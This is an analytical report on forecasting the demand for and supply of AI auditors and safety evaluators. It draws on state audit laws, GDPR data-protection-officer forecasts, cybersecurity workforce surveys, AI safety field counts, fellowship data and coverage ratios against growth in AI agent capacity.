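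DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares the three state laws. All require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks and report serious safety incidents. Only Illinois also requires an independent audit. A federal draft bill would license audit organisations, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme, but neither requires an audit yet.

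A forecaster should give separate forecasts of demand with and without a proposed law. If a bill has a 20% chance of passing and would create about 1,000 auditing jobs, the average is 200 jobs, but the actual result will be either about 1,000 or none.

Under the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each promised to set up an internal team to check that their models are safe and to bring in an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company could keep its promise with an audit contract of any size.

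The Illinois duty is more specific. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer that qualifies after the start of 2028 gets 90 days before the duty applies.

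The European duties cover many more organisations, but they require fewer outside auditors than the term "conformity assessment" suggests. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, check their own compliance. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people, who can be existing staff.

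Parliament and member states postponed the 2026 and 2027 deadlines partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. A 2025 forecast that correctly estimated how much work the Act would create would still have placed most of that work at least 16 months too early.

### Calculating demand from a duty to audit

A bottom-up forecast multiplies the parts of the workload:

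auditors needed = organisations covered × audits per year × person-days per audit ÷ working days per auditor

The Illinois bill requires one audit a year but doesn't specify how long an audit should take. The other inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer could vary.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | 6 | 20 |
| Audits per organisation per year | 1 | 1 |
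| Person-days per audit | 100 | 1,500 |
| Working days per auditor per year | 200 | 150 |
| **Full-time auditors needed** | **3** | **200** |

The low case assumes that five people spend four weeks at each developer, mainly checking documents and controls. The high case assumes that ten people spend about seven months at each developer and repeat some of the technical tests. It also assumes that auditors have fewer days for audits because they spend more time on training and finding clients.

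The high estimate is 67 times the low one. Person-days account for a factor of 15, the number of organisations for 3.3 and working days for 1.3. The depth of the audit therefore matters most, and the law leaves much of that to "generally accepted auditing standards", which the profession has yet to settle for frontier AI. Developers may also require auditors to read confidential material on site without taking copies, which would slow the work. Better software could speed it up.

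Even the high case of 200 auditors is small compared with most published counts of postings. This estimate excludes the developers' own staff, who have to prepare evidence and answer questions, and assumes that audits are spread evenly over the year. If every developer wanted its audit in the same quarter, the high case would require 800 auditors for that quarter and none for the rest of the year.

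For a broader law, the number of organisations would matter more. Suppose a government required yearly audits of 1,000 to 50,000 organisations that use high-risk systems, and each audit took 5 to 30 person-days. With the same working days as before, this would require between 25 and 10,000 auditors. The number of organisations accounts for a factor of 50 in that range, and the length of the audit for only a factor of 6.

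Duties that an organisation's own staff can meet need a different calculation, because the work continues all year. If 50,000 organisations each assigned a tenth of one employee's time to AI oversight, the total would equal 5,000 full-time jobs, but most of those organisations would probably never advertise a job for this work.

The first Illinois reports should narrow the estimates. The bill requires each report to describe the audit's method and list the people involved. Developers must publish a copy, although they may redact parts. From 2028, researchers may be able to replace the assumed team sizes with real ones, but they would still need to know how many days each person worked.

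### Data protection officers before and after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a real-world test of this kind of forecast. From May 2018, it required public authorities, and companies that monitor people or process sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. In 2016, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) predicted that this would require at least 28,000 officers.

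IAPP started with official counts of companies that had more than 250 employees. It assumed that about 15% of these had at least 5,000 employees and would need an officer. It also assumed that up to half of the large companies in data-intensive industries such as transport would need one, as would all of those in information and communication. These assumptions gave 11,790 officers. Adding 7,761 for financial institutions and life insurers and about 4,500 for American companies brought the private-sector total to around 24,000. For the public sector, IAPP divided 19 million employees into 19,000 agencies of 1,000 people and assumed that five agencies would share each officer, which added about 4,000.

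Later that year, Pfeifle and Heimes's *Study: GDPR's global reach to require at least 75,000 DPOs worldwide* extended the forecast to other countries. They doubled the American figure to 9,000 and scaled it by each country's trade with the EU, which produced an estimate of 7,568 officers for China, for example. The precision is spurious, since a country's trade in goods is a poor guide to how many of its companies process Europeans' personal data.

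Fennessy reports in *Study: An estimated 500K organizations have registered DPOs across Europe* that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered a data protection officer a year after the GDPR took effect. This estimate is about 18 times the 28,000 that IAPP had predicted. It is based on at least 376,306 registrations in 12 countries and is much firmer than the forecasts.

Part of that gap arises because IAPP forecast the number of officers, while the later figure is the number of organisations. One officer can serve several organisations. In France, almost 52,000 organisations shared just under 18,000 officers. If the same ratio held across Europe, there were about 170,000 officers, six times the forecast. Germany already required officers before the GDPR and accounted for nearly 200,000 of the organisations. Excluding German organisations reduces the estimate to about 100,000 officers,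 still well above the forecast, which had included German companies.

The forecast was probably low mainly because IAPP left out every small and medium-sized company to be conservative, while acknowledging that many of them would need an officer. IAPP had called 28,000 a minimum, so the higher outcome didn't contradict the forecast. But a minimum without an upper limit was of little use to anyone planning courses or recruitment.

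The model also lacked a compliance rate. IAPP's *Only nine percent of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR* found that nearly three in four organisations subject to GDPR had appointed a data protection officer, including some that didn't have to. But CDG 82's *RGPD & Mutualisation* (2025), a study of French local government, found that only 52.1% of communes had named one, although the law requires all of them to. An audit forecast should allow for both voluntary audits and required audits that don't happen.

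Appointments also continued long after the deadline. By 2025, 109,249 French organisations had an officer, according to CNIL (2026), France's data protection authority. That is more than double the figure after the first year. For a broad audit law, a gradual adoption curve with a ceiling based on how many organisations the law covers would probably fit better than a sudden jump on the day it takes effect.

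These appointments may have led to few job postings. In a survey that Pfeifle and Heimes reported before the deadline, four in ten companies planned to appoint their existing privacy leader, and half planned to appoint or train another employee. Fewer than 10% expected to recruit or contract from outside. If the same share held for all 28,000 predicted positions, fewer than 2,800 would have gone to outsiders. However, the respondents were IAPP members and readers, so their companies were more likely than others to have privacy staff already.

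Under the Illinois law, an AI developer can't appoint its own employee as the auditor. But the audit firm can assign its existing staff, so even a correct forecast of the audit work could be far too high as a forecast of job postings.

### The cybersecurity workforce gap

Cybersecurity is a cautionary example of forecasting from what managers say they need. For years, ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, published a "workforce gap". It surveyed professionals on how many people their organisations needed and subtracted the number already working.

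The estimated worldwide need for cybersecurity workers rose from 9.5 million to 10.2 million in 2024, and the gap between that need and the workforce grew by 19%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports that the workforce grew by only 0.1%, to 5.5 million. LinkedIn's data showed new cybersecurity postings falling in many countries, including the United States. Anyone who used the growing gap to forecast hiring would have expected hundreds of thousands of new jobs, but the workforce grew by only about 5,500 people.

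The gap measured need rather than demand, since managers could say they needed more staff without having the budget to hire them. Estimates also varied widely. Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, lists published figures of 2.8, 3.5, 4 and 4.8 million and concludes that nobody knows the exact number. Some people in the field dispute that there is a shortage at all. SANS, a security training company, quotes Helen Patton, a former security chief at Cisco, as saying "we don't actually have a talent shortage in cybersecurity".

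ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025) explains that respondents now considered critical skills a more important need than extra people. A survey that asked AI companies how many more evaluators they need would have the same weakness. It would be more useful to ask how many positions they have the money to fill in the next 12 months, then check a year later how many they filled.

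### How to state a forecast

A forecast should specify what it counts, when the count will happen, how uncertain the forecaster is and how someone will decide whether it was right. "Demand for AI auditors will grow rapidly" does none of these. Here is a better version, with invented numbers:

There is an 80% probability that US employers will place between 700 and 3,500 new postings for specialist AI assurance jobs during 2028. A specialist job is one in which testing, evaluating or auditing AI systems makes up most of the listed duties. The count will use Lightcast data downloaded on 31 March 2029 and a classifier frozen in December 2026. Two readers will check a sample of the postings the classifier flags and a sample of those it doesn't, and the published total will correct for the errors they find.

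The rule for deciding the outcome should also cover foreseeable problems. For example, if Lightcast adds sources before 2029, the forecaster could count only postings from websites that Lightcast already scraped in 2026. The forecaster should also state in advance which figure counts if Lightcast revises the data.

Where possible, forecasters should base the width of the interval on past forecast errors. AI postings fell by almost half in one year, so a range of plus or minus 10% on a two-year forecast would be hard to defend. A forecaster who publishes many 80% intervals can check later whether about four in five contained the outcome. A no-change forecast is also worth publishing each time, since the trend forecasts did worse than no change in all three backtests.

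Forecasts of audit work can use a count that doesn't depend on job postings, such as the number of different people listed in audit reports published under the Illinois law by the end of 2029. Forecasters would need a rule for cases where a developer redacts the names. They could use the number of people listed if the report still gives it, and leave the developer out of the count if it doesn't.

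## Counting the people qualified to do the work

Evaluating or auditing an AI system requires no licence, and no common examination shows who is competent to do it. A count of people qualified to do this work therefore has to use some other observable sign of competence, and the total depends on which sign is chosen, much as a count of job postings depends on the keywords.

### Signs of competence

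| Sign | Whom the count wrongly includes | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current job | Campaigners and support staff at AI safety organisations | Lawyers and risk managers who do the work under another title |
| Publications | Researchers who have never tested a real product | Engineers and auditors who don't publish |
| Completed fellowship | Beginners who still need supervision | People who learned on the job |
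| Certificate | People who passed an exam but have never done the work | Most engineers who test advanced models |
| Skills on an online profile | Anyone who adds the skill | People who don't update their profiles |

A sample of someone's work is better evidence than any of these. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. But only METR sees the results, and a candidate who fails there could still audit a bank's credit model well.

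Certificates should be easy to count, because the associations that award them know who holds them. IAPP's AI governance certificate tests knowledge of AI law, risk frameworks and the controls an organisation needs when it builds or uses AI. ISACA's AI audit certificate is for people who already hold an auditing qualification, and covers AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques. Passing either exam is reasonable evidence that someone could do much of the Macquarie governance manager's job, or check a company's documents against a standard. But both exams are multiple choice, and candidates don't have to run a model on a task, find a bug in a transcript or judge whether the model is hiding what it can do. A pass therefore doesn't show that someone could evaluate a frontier model (one of the most advanced at the time). The number of holders also wouldn't show how many use the qualification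 at work. Few of the US privacy postings asked for IAPP's AI certificate.

People's descriptions of their own work can change much faster than the workforce does. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) found more than 300 researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, where researchers choose their own tags. That was up from 45 in 2022, a growth rate of about 88% a year. McAleese estimated that staff numbers at organisations working on AI policy, governance and advocacy grew by only about 30% a year. Some of the newly tagged researchers must be new to the subject, but others had probably studied regulation or ethics for years and relabelled their work. AI skills are even easier to add on LinkedIn, where members don't need to have published anything. If self-declared skills grow faster than job postings, that is therefore poor evidence of a surplus of overseers.

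### McAleese's count of the AI safety field

In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents were working on AI safety, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. He used Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it. He then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents each one had working on safety.

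Only some of these people test AI systems for a living. The evaluation category has three organisations: the UK AI Security Institute with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, with 19. These 100 people are about a sixth of the technical total. Five small AI security organisations add 21. Many researchers in other categories could presumably do evaluation work too, so the supply may be larger than this rough count of specialists. In the non-technical list, 79 of the 489 people work at organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy. They may influence policy without being able to judge whether a system complies with it.

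The count probably misses a lot of people. One reader who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Californian research group, estimated it had 18 technical staff on safety, where McAleese had listed 10. The same reader pointed out the list left out many Chinese groups, American "responsible AI" initiatives and academics who work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed that he was really counting people at AI safety organisations. The list also overcounted in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the governance of highly advanced AI.

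The figures for AI developers look especially low. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Anthropic placed 253 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board in three years. Many were for information security, policy or operations, but a company advertising that many jobs probably had more than 40 people on technical safety. Developers don't usually publish staff lists, so an estimate from their websites is close to a guess.

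For assurance as a whole, the list's biggest omission is ordinary businesses. It includes no banks, law firms, accountancy firms or certification bodies, so it leaves out RSI Security's auditors and the privacy lawyers who now approve uses of AI. It counts only one professional community, and most of the people who check AI systems for compliance may be outside it.

### How fast the field is growing

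McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. He reports growth of about 30% a year for non-technical staff, but he fitted a straight line to those numbers. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so it has no constant percentage growth rate.

The historical numbers have a more serious problem, because the curve seems to apply each organisation's single published headcount to every year since its founding. This would overstate the field's past size and understate its growth. Google DeepMind, for example, would already have had 30 safety staff in 2010. The organisations founded by 2016 add up to 108 people, but McAleese's 2022 analysis put fewer than 50 in the field in 2016.

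His two snapshots avoid that problem. Between 2022 and 2025, his estimate of technical staff rose from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, and his estimate of non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. But he searched more thoroughly the second time, so part of the increase is people he had missed before. For technical staff, the two methods have opposite biases and give similar results, so growth of 20% to 30% a year is plausible. The 71% is much less reliable, because nobody knows how many of the additional 400 people were already in the field in 2022.

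### Applicants, places and alumni

The best data on people entering the field come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the applicants for its summer 2026 programme:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
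| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026) reports that 108 of the 126 applicants who received offers accepted. Applicants could choose several tracks. Of those who chose the empirical track, which is mostly experiments on AI models, 6.4% received an offer from it. The rate was 5.4% for technical governance, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure.

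Competition for MATS places increased from about 15 applicants per place for the summer 2025 cohort to about 18 a year later. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) shows that completed applications rose from 1,454 to 2,210. Places rose more slowly, from 98 (MATS, *Summer 2025*) to 120 (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

MATS is also moving from two programmes a year to three, starting with an autumn 2026 cohort. If each one took 108 people, MATS would train 324 a year. The technical field McAleese counted, at 604 people and growing by 21% a year, would add about 127 in its next year. These numbers are compatible if many fellows already worked in the field, do policy work, take jobs at organisations missing from his list or replace people who leave. Otherwise, MATS alone would be training about 2.5 times as many people as the field absorbs.

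The share of fellows who go on to work in AI safety is less certain than the programmes' advertising suggests. MATS states that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, puts the share at around 80%. However, that analysis covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which alumni who left the field have less reason to do, and it relied partly on subjective judgement to decide whose work was AI safety.

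An older survey shows how much a result can depend on the people who don't reply. Richards (2024) reported that 78% of the 72 respondents from MATS's first four programmes were working on alignment. Only 46% of alumni responded, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The 78% also includes 29% who were doing independent research. Some of them may have had grants, but they didn't hold posts that a count of job postings would include.

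Other programmes give even less detail. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* notes that LASR Labs, a research programme, claims only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Talos, which trains people for AI policy work, gives its figure of 70% (58 out of 83) only in an appeal for donations. Neither has published an impact report.

Even an accurate placement rate wouldn't show that the training made people competent, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 20 can choose people who would have found jobs anyway. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, respondents credited the programme mostly with giving them connections and a stronger résumé, and less with developing their skills directly, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. Completing a fellowship may therefore reflect the selection process more than the summer's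 work.

### METR's search for staff

Despite all these applicants, some employers say they can't find enough people. In August 2026, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the main limit on AI safety research was talent, not money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, says METR had 35 people and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes wanted a team several times larger and was confident of raising the money for it. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about models' internal reasoning, and hoped the field would grow tenfold.

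METR seems to be growing slowly. McAleese estimated that it had 31 technical staff in September 2025, and it had 35 people in August 2026. If the 35 include non-technical staff, its technical staff grew even less, if at all.

The $503,000 is less striking next to METR's earlier advertisements:

| Job at METR | Date of advertisement | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | May 2024 or earlier | $180,000 to $420,000 |
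| Head of the team that writes evaluation tasks | May 2024 or earlier | $209,000 to $555,000 |
| Researcher | March 2026 or earlier | $250,000 to $450,000, or more for exceptional people |
| Evaluation engineer | 2026 | $286,000 to $503,000 |

One of METR's older jobs paid up to $555,000, so salaries of half a million dollars predate the 2026 shortage. Between the two most comparable jobs, research engineer and evaluation engineer, the bottom of the salary range rose by 59% and the top by 20%. This is consistent with METR having to pay more for less experienced hires, but the two jobs aren't identical, and METR may instead have stopped considering candidates at the lower end.

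A shortage of talent is also not entirely separate from a shortage of money. METR pays salaries close to those of AI companies but offers no shares. OpenAI gives its misalignment researcher equity as well as a salary, and at a fast-growing company the equity could be worth more than the salary. METR's offer may therefore be far lower for someone choosing between the two. An employer can have enough money for its own pay scale and still be unable to match competitors' offers. METR also wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, which rules out some people who could do the work elsewhere.

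METR's president, Chris Painter, thought that more employees of AI companies might join the field if there were a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then expand very quickly. If so, the shortage is not fixed, because many qualified people already work for the companies that METR evaluates. The Chinese article also mentions an open letter in July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies warned about the speed of AI development. If 5% of them had the right skills and moved to METR, its staff would almost triple.

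*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes one such move. Joe Benton left Anthropic in late August and announced in September that he would join METR. The number of experienced safety researchers stayed the same, but the number working independently of AI developers rose by one. The second number is the relevant one for a law that requires outside auditors, like the one in Illinois. The move made little difference to the total amount of safety work, and Anthropic presumably had to look for a replacement.

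### Staff at public institutions

McAleese's list also gives rough figures for government bodies: 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute (50 of them technical), 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These are McAleese's own 2025 estimates from public information, not official staff numbers, and are meant to include only people who work on AI safety.

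McAleese's estimate for the British institute is probably low. If each of the institute's 215 postings on the 80,000 Hours board had led to one hire and nobody had left, it would have had nearly three times as many people as he estimated, although expressions of interest, repeated advertisements and departures could explain much of the difference.

The institute's four specific vacancies in October 2026 show that it was still recruiting, but they can't show a shortage, because an organisation of that size would have a few vacancies even if every search went smoothly. Public bodies may require citizenship, a security clearance or residence in a particular city, which can leave a government short of candidates even in a country with plenty of qualified people.

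### Too many applicants and too few experienced people

AI safety can have a surplus of applicants and a shortage of staff at the same time because most applicants don't yet have the skills employers need. METR, for example, wants someone who can run an evaluation, notice that the result looks wrong and explain it to a developer or a regulator, which a typical fellowship applicant still wants to learn how to do.

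Money doesn't solve the problem quickly, because beginners need supervision from the same people who are scarce. The immediate gain from hiring a beginner is:

gain = work the beginner does − work the supervisor gives up

Suppose a new evaluator does half as much work as an experienced one in the first year and takes up 60% of an experienced colleague's time. Hiring that person reduces the team's output that year by a tenth of an experienced evaluator's work. The team could therefore have ample funding and thousands of applicants and still reject nearly all of them. If good training cut the supervision to 20% of a colleague's time, the same recruit would instead add 30% of an experienced evaluator's work.

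The loss in the first year could still be a good investment if the recruit stayed and became an expert. But if another employer hires that expert away, the team that did the training gets nothing back. Small evaluation groups have good reason to worry about this when AI companies can offer equity. This risk is also a reason for charities to pay for fellowships, since a donor who cares about the whole field doesn't lose out when a trainee changes employer.

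Experience also takes time to build. In McAleese's list, all three organisations in the evaluation category date from 2023, so even someone who joined one at the start would have less than four years there by the end of 2026. Employers that want long experience have to hire from neighbouring fields such as security testing or machine-learning research, where candidates usually have other offers.

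Training takes a lot of supervision. MATS's summer 2026 programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows. That many mentors is equal to about one in six of the technical staff on McAleese's list, although some of the mentors work on policy or at organisations he missed. But for summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and only 57 took part. MATS may have turned the others down because they weren't good enough, or because it had too few places for fellows. If it had too few places, more money would produce more training.

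Better AI could shift the balance either way. If a model can do the first reading of a transcript, an employer needs the beginner who used to do it less. But a model that answers the beginner's routine questions also saves the supervisor's time.

### What pay, delays and rejections can show

Rejection rates are the weakest of the usual signs of how many people are qualified. Someone who applies to ten fellowships and gets into one counts as nine rejections, so a field can look more crowded simply because people send more applications. The rate also depends on how many applications the staff can read. MATS's largest cut, which removed about 1,190 people, used scores from a language model to reduce the pool to a size that mentors could review. Many of them may have been unsuitable, but the cut would have removed a lot of applicants whatever their quality.

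A better measure of wasted talent is the number of applicants whom mentors assessed and thought worth ranking. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. This suggests that the programme could have been 50% larger while still taking only ranked applicants, but not that it turned away 2,000 capable researchers.

Applications also predict performance poorly. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts and found that the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in ratings. In random pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted applicant scored higher on a standard coding test 70% to 78% of the time, but fellows' scores had almost no correlation with their mentors' ratings. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

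That recommendation goes a little beyond the evidence, because only admitted fellows have ratings. Applicants with low coding scores rarely got in, and those who did must have had other strengths, which could hide a real link between coding and performance. The results still make it risky to assume that a rejected applicant couldn't do the work. Some of the people MATS turned away would surely have done better than some of those it admitted.

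Pay is more informative when comparing similar jobs over time. In a real shortage, employers should bid against each other, and pay should rise faster than for similar work, such as ordinary machine-learning engineering. A high salary alone shows only that the skills are valuable, and these candidates could earn a lot in jobs unrelated to safety. Non-profits and governments may be unable to raise pay, in which case a shortage would leave posts unfilled instead.

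Without recruitment records, it is hard to tell why job postings stay open for a long time, as some have on OpenAI's careers page. The results of METR's trials of applicants would be better evidence. If few applicants pass, the skills are probably scarce, at least by METR's standard. If many pass and METR doesn't make offers, it lacks money or managers.

Employer surveys about a "skills gap" usually don't separate these explanations. A manager can report a gap because nobody suitable applied, the budget was too small or existing staff need a course. Managers also lose nothing by reporting one, and associations that sell training and certificates benefit when the gap looks large. Cybersecurity had a reported gap of millions of workers in a year when its workforce hardly grew. Barnes's statement is better evidence than a typical survey answer because METR backs it with advertised jobs and published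 salaries, but it is still the view of one employer with very high standards. A survey of AI evaluators' employers would be much more useful if they reported how many funded jobs they tried to fill, how many candidates passed the final test and how many of those candidates turned the job down.

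## Comparing the supply of overseers with the growth of deployment

Whether there are enough qualified overseers depends on what they have to oversee. Judging by McAleese's two counts, the number of technical AI safety staff grows by about 26% a year. That is faster than the number of frontier models grows if developers don't increase how many they release each year. But it is far slower than the growth of computing capacity for AI agents, which increased 4.6-fold in a year.

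### Choosing a denominator

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The amount of auditing depends mainly on how many models there are, while the amount of monitoring depends on how much the models do. Checking how organisations use AI is additional work, and the amount depends on the number of organisations.

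| Denominator | Oversight it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released | Tests before release | Ignores how widely people use each model |
| Organisations using AI | Internal governance and compliance audits | Counts a shop with one chatbot the same as a bank with a hundred models |
| Users | Complaints and user-safety incidents | Treats an occasional question like a full day's use |
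| Agents running | Monitoring during use | Hard to observe from outside the AI companies |
| Computing capacity for agents | Growth in the amount to monitor | Measures what the hardware could do, whether or not anyone uses it |

The number of frontier models is small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, or roughly 15 a year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A few hundred people could examine them all in some depth.

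The number of organisations using AI depends on what counts as use. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business and a Gartner survey in which 17% had deployed agents. These figures are second-hand and come from different surveys, but an audit requirement limited to agents would cover far fewer organisations than one for any use of AI.

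Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. More users probably mean more complaints and emergencies for staff such as OpenAI's user-safety analysts, but not necessarily more evaluations, because one evaluation of a model benefits everyone who uses it.

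Agents are harder to count. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examines 30 widely deployed agent products, but one product can run in millions of sessions at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) instead estimates how many agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could support. If they ran nonstop on the most capable current models, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so this means roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. If McAleese's 600 technical staff did nothing but watch agents, each would have at least 55,000 to watch.

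The 4.6-fold growth in capacity is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the larger figure uses an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. This index is probably the better measure for agents, which work through long tasks and have to keep a lot of material in memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now account for most commercial AI traffic.

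### A coverage ratio

A coverage ratio compares the number of reviews that qualified people could do with the number needed:

coverage = (qualified people × systems each can review per year) ÷ systems needing review

A ratio of 1 means there are just enough people to review every system once. Suppose 100 evaluators, the number McAleese found at three specialist organisations, review 15 frontier models a year. If each review takes ten people two months, each team can complete six reviews a year, or 0.6 per person.

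| Case | People | Reviews per person | Reviews needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.6 | 15 | 4 |
| Only half of them are qualified | 50 | 0.6 | 15 | 2 |
| Each review takes four months | 100 | 0.3 | 15 | 2 |
| Each model needs four reviews a year | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 1 |
| 1,000 business systems also need review | 100 | 0.6 | 1,015 | 0.06 |

The last case is too pessimistic because it assumes that reviewing a bank's chatbot takes as long as reviewing a frontier model. If one person could review a business system in two weeks, about 40 people could cover all 1,000 in a year. A separate ratio for each kind of oversight is better, since the people, the time per review and the number of systems all differ.

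The number of reviews each person completes can fall even when AI systems become safer. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's red teamers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The effect on the length of a whole review depends on how much of it is spent on such searches. If one search took ten minutes of a 200-hour review, a 40-fold increase would lengthen the review by about 3%, but a test plan with dozens of these searches could need many more people.

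For coverage to stay level, total reviews (the number of people times reviews per person) have to grow as fast as the number of systems. If the number of people grows 26% in a year while the work grows to 4.6 times its previous size, each person has to review about 3.7 times as much as the year before (4.6 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 3.7).

### Postings compared with capacity

LinkedIn's loosely defined count of AI safety roles grew 91% in a year. If those roles are job postings, the number of postings per unit of capacity to run agents fell by nearly 60%, because 1.91 ÷ 4.6 is about 0.42. Other reasonable comparisons give very different results:

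| Workforce measure | Deployment measure | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Safety postings, 1.91 times | Capacity to run agents, 4.6 times | −58% |
| Safety postings, 1.91 times | Computing capacity, 2.6 times | −27% |
| Safety postings, 1.91 times | Computing power of newly sold chips, 2.5 times | −24% |
| Technical safety staff, 1.26 times | Capacity to run agents, 4.6 times | −73% |
| Technical safety staff, 1.26 times | Frontier models, if releases stay level | +26% |

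The 2.5 is average yearly growth since 2024, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The table is only a rough guide because the periods don't match exactly. McAleese's staff figures, for example, end in 2025.

The fall of nearly 60% compares postings, which are a flow, with capacity, which is a stock that includes chips sold in earlier years, so it doesn't measure a shortfall of overseers. If a field starts this year with 1,000 people, hires 382 (91% more than the 200 it hired last year) and loses 100, its workforce grows by only 28%. Comparing staff with capacity, both of which are stocks, therefore gives an even larger fall. It still wouldn't show how many people the work requires.

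One evaluation can serve every user of a model, so a company that runs the same tested model in ten times as many sessions doesn't need ten times as much testing before release. Many sessions also need little review. An agent that tidies meeting notes can do less damage than one that moves money. If most new capacity goes to agents that can do little damage, the need for human reviewers will grow much more slowly than capacity. The need could grow faster than capacity if companies give agents more access. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm from a mistake rises with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

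Capacity can also overstate the need for overseers, because agents that nobody runs don't need oversight. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so the chips are probably in use. Li and Bye, who look further ahead, think that supply could outgrow demand and leave a glut of agents.

### Signs of overloaded oversight

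Overseers' own records would be better evidence. A shortage of overseers might lead evaluators to turn down requests, developers to shorten testing and audits to pile up, but each of these can have another cause. An evaluator might decline a job to protect its independence, and a developer might cut testing from four weeks to one to meet a launch date even though testers are available. Audits under the Illinois law can't pile up before 2028, when the duty starts. METR has said that a lack of staff limits what it can study, which is a sign of strain, but only at one organisation.

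There is a more detailed record of software flaws that AI has found and people have yet to repair. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of that ledger by VulnCheck, a security company. As of 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that had been sent to the projects' maintainers.

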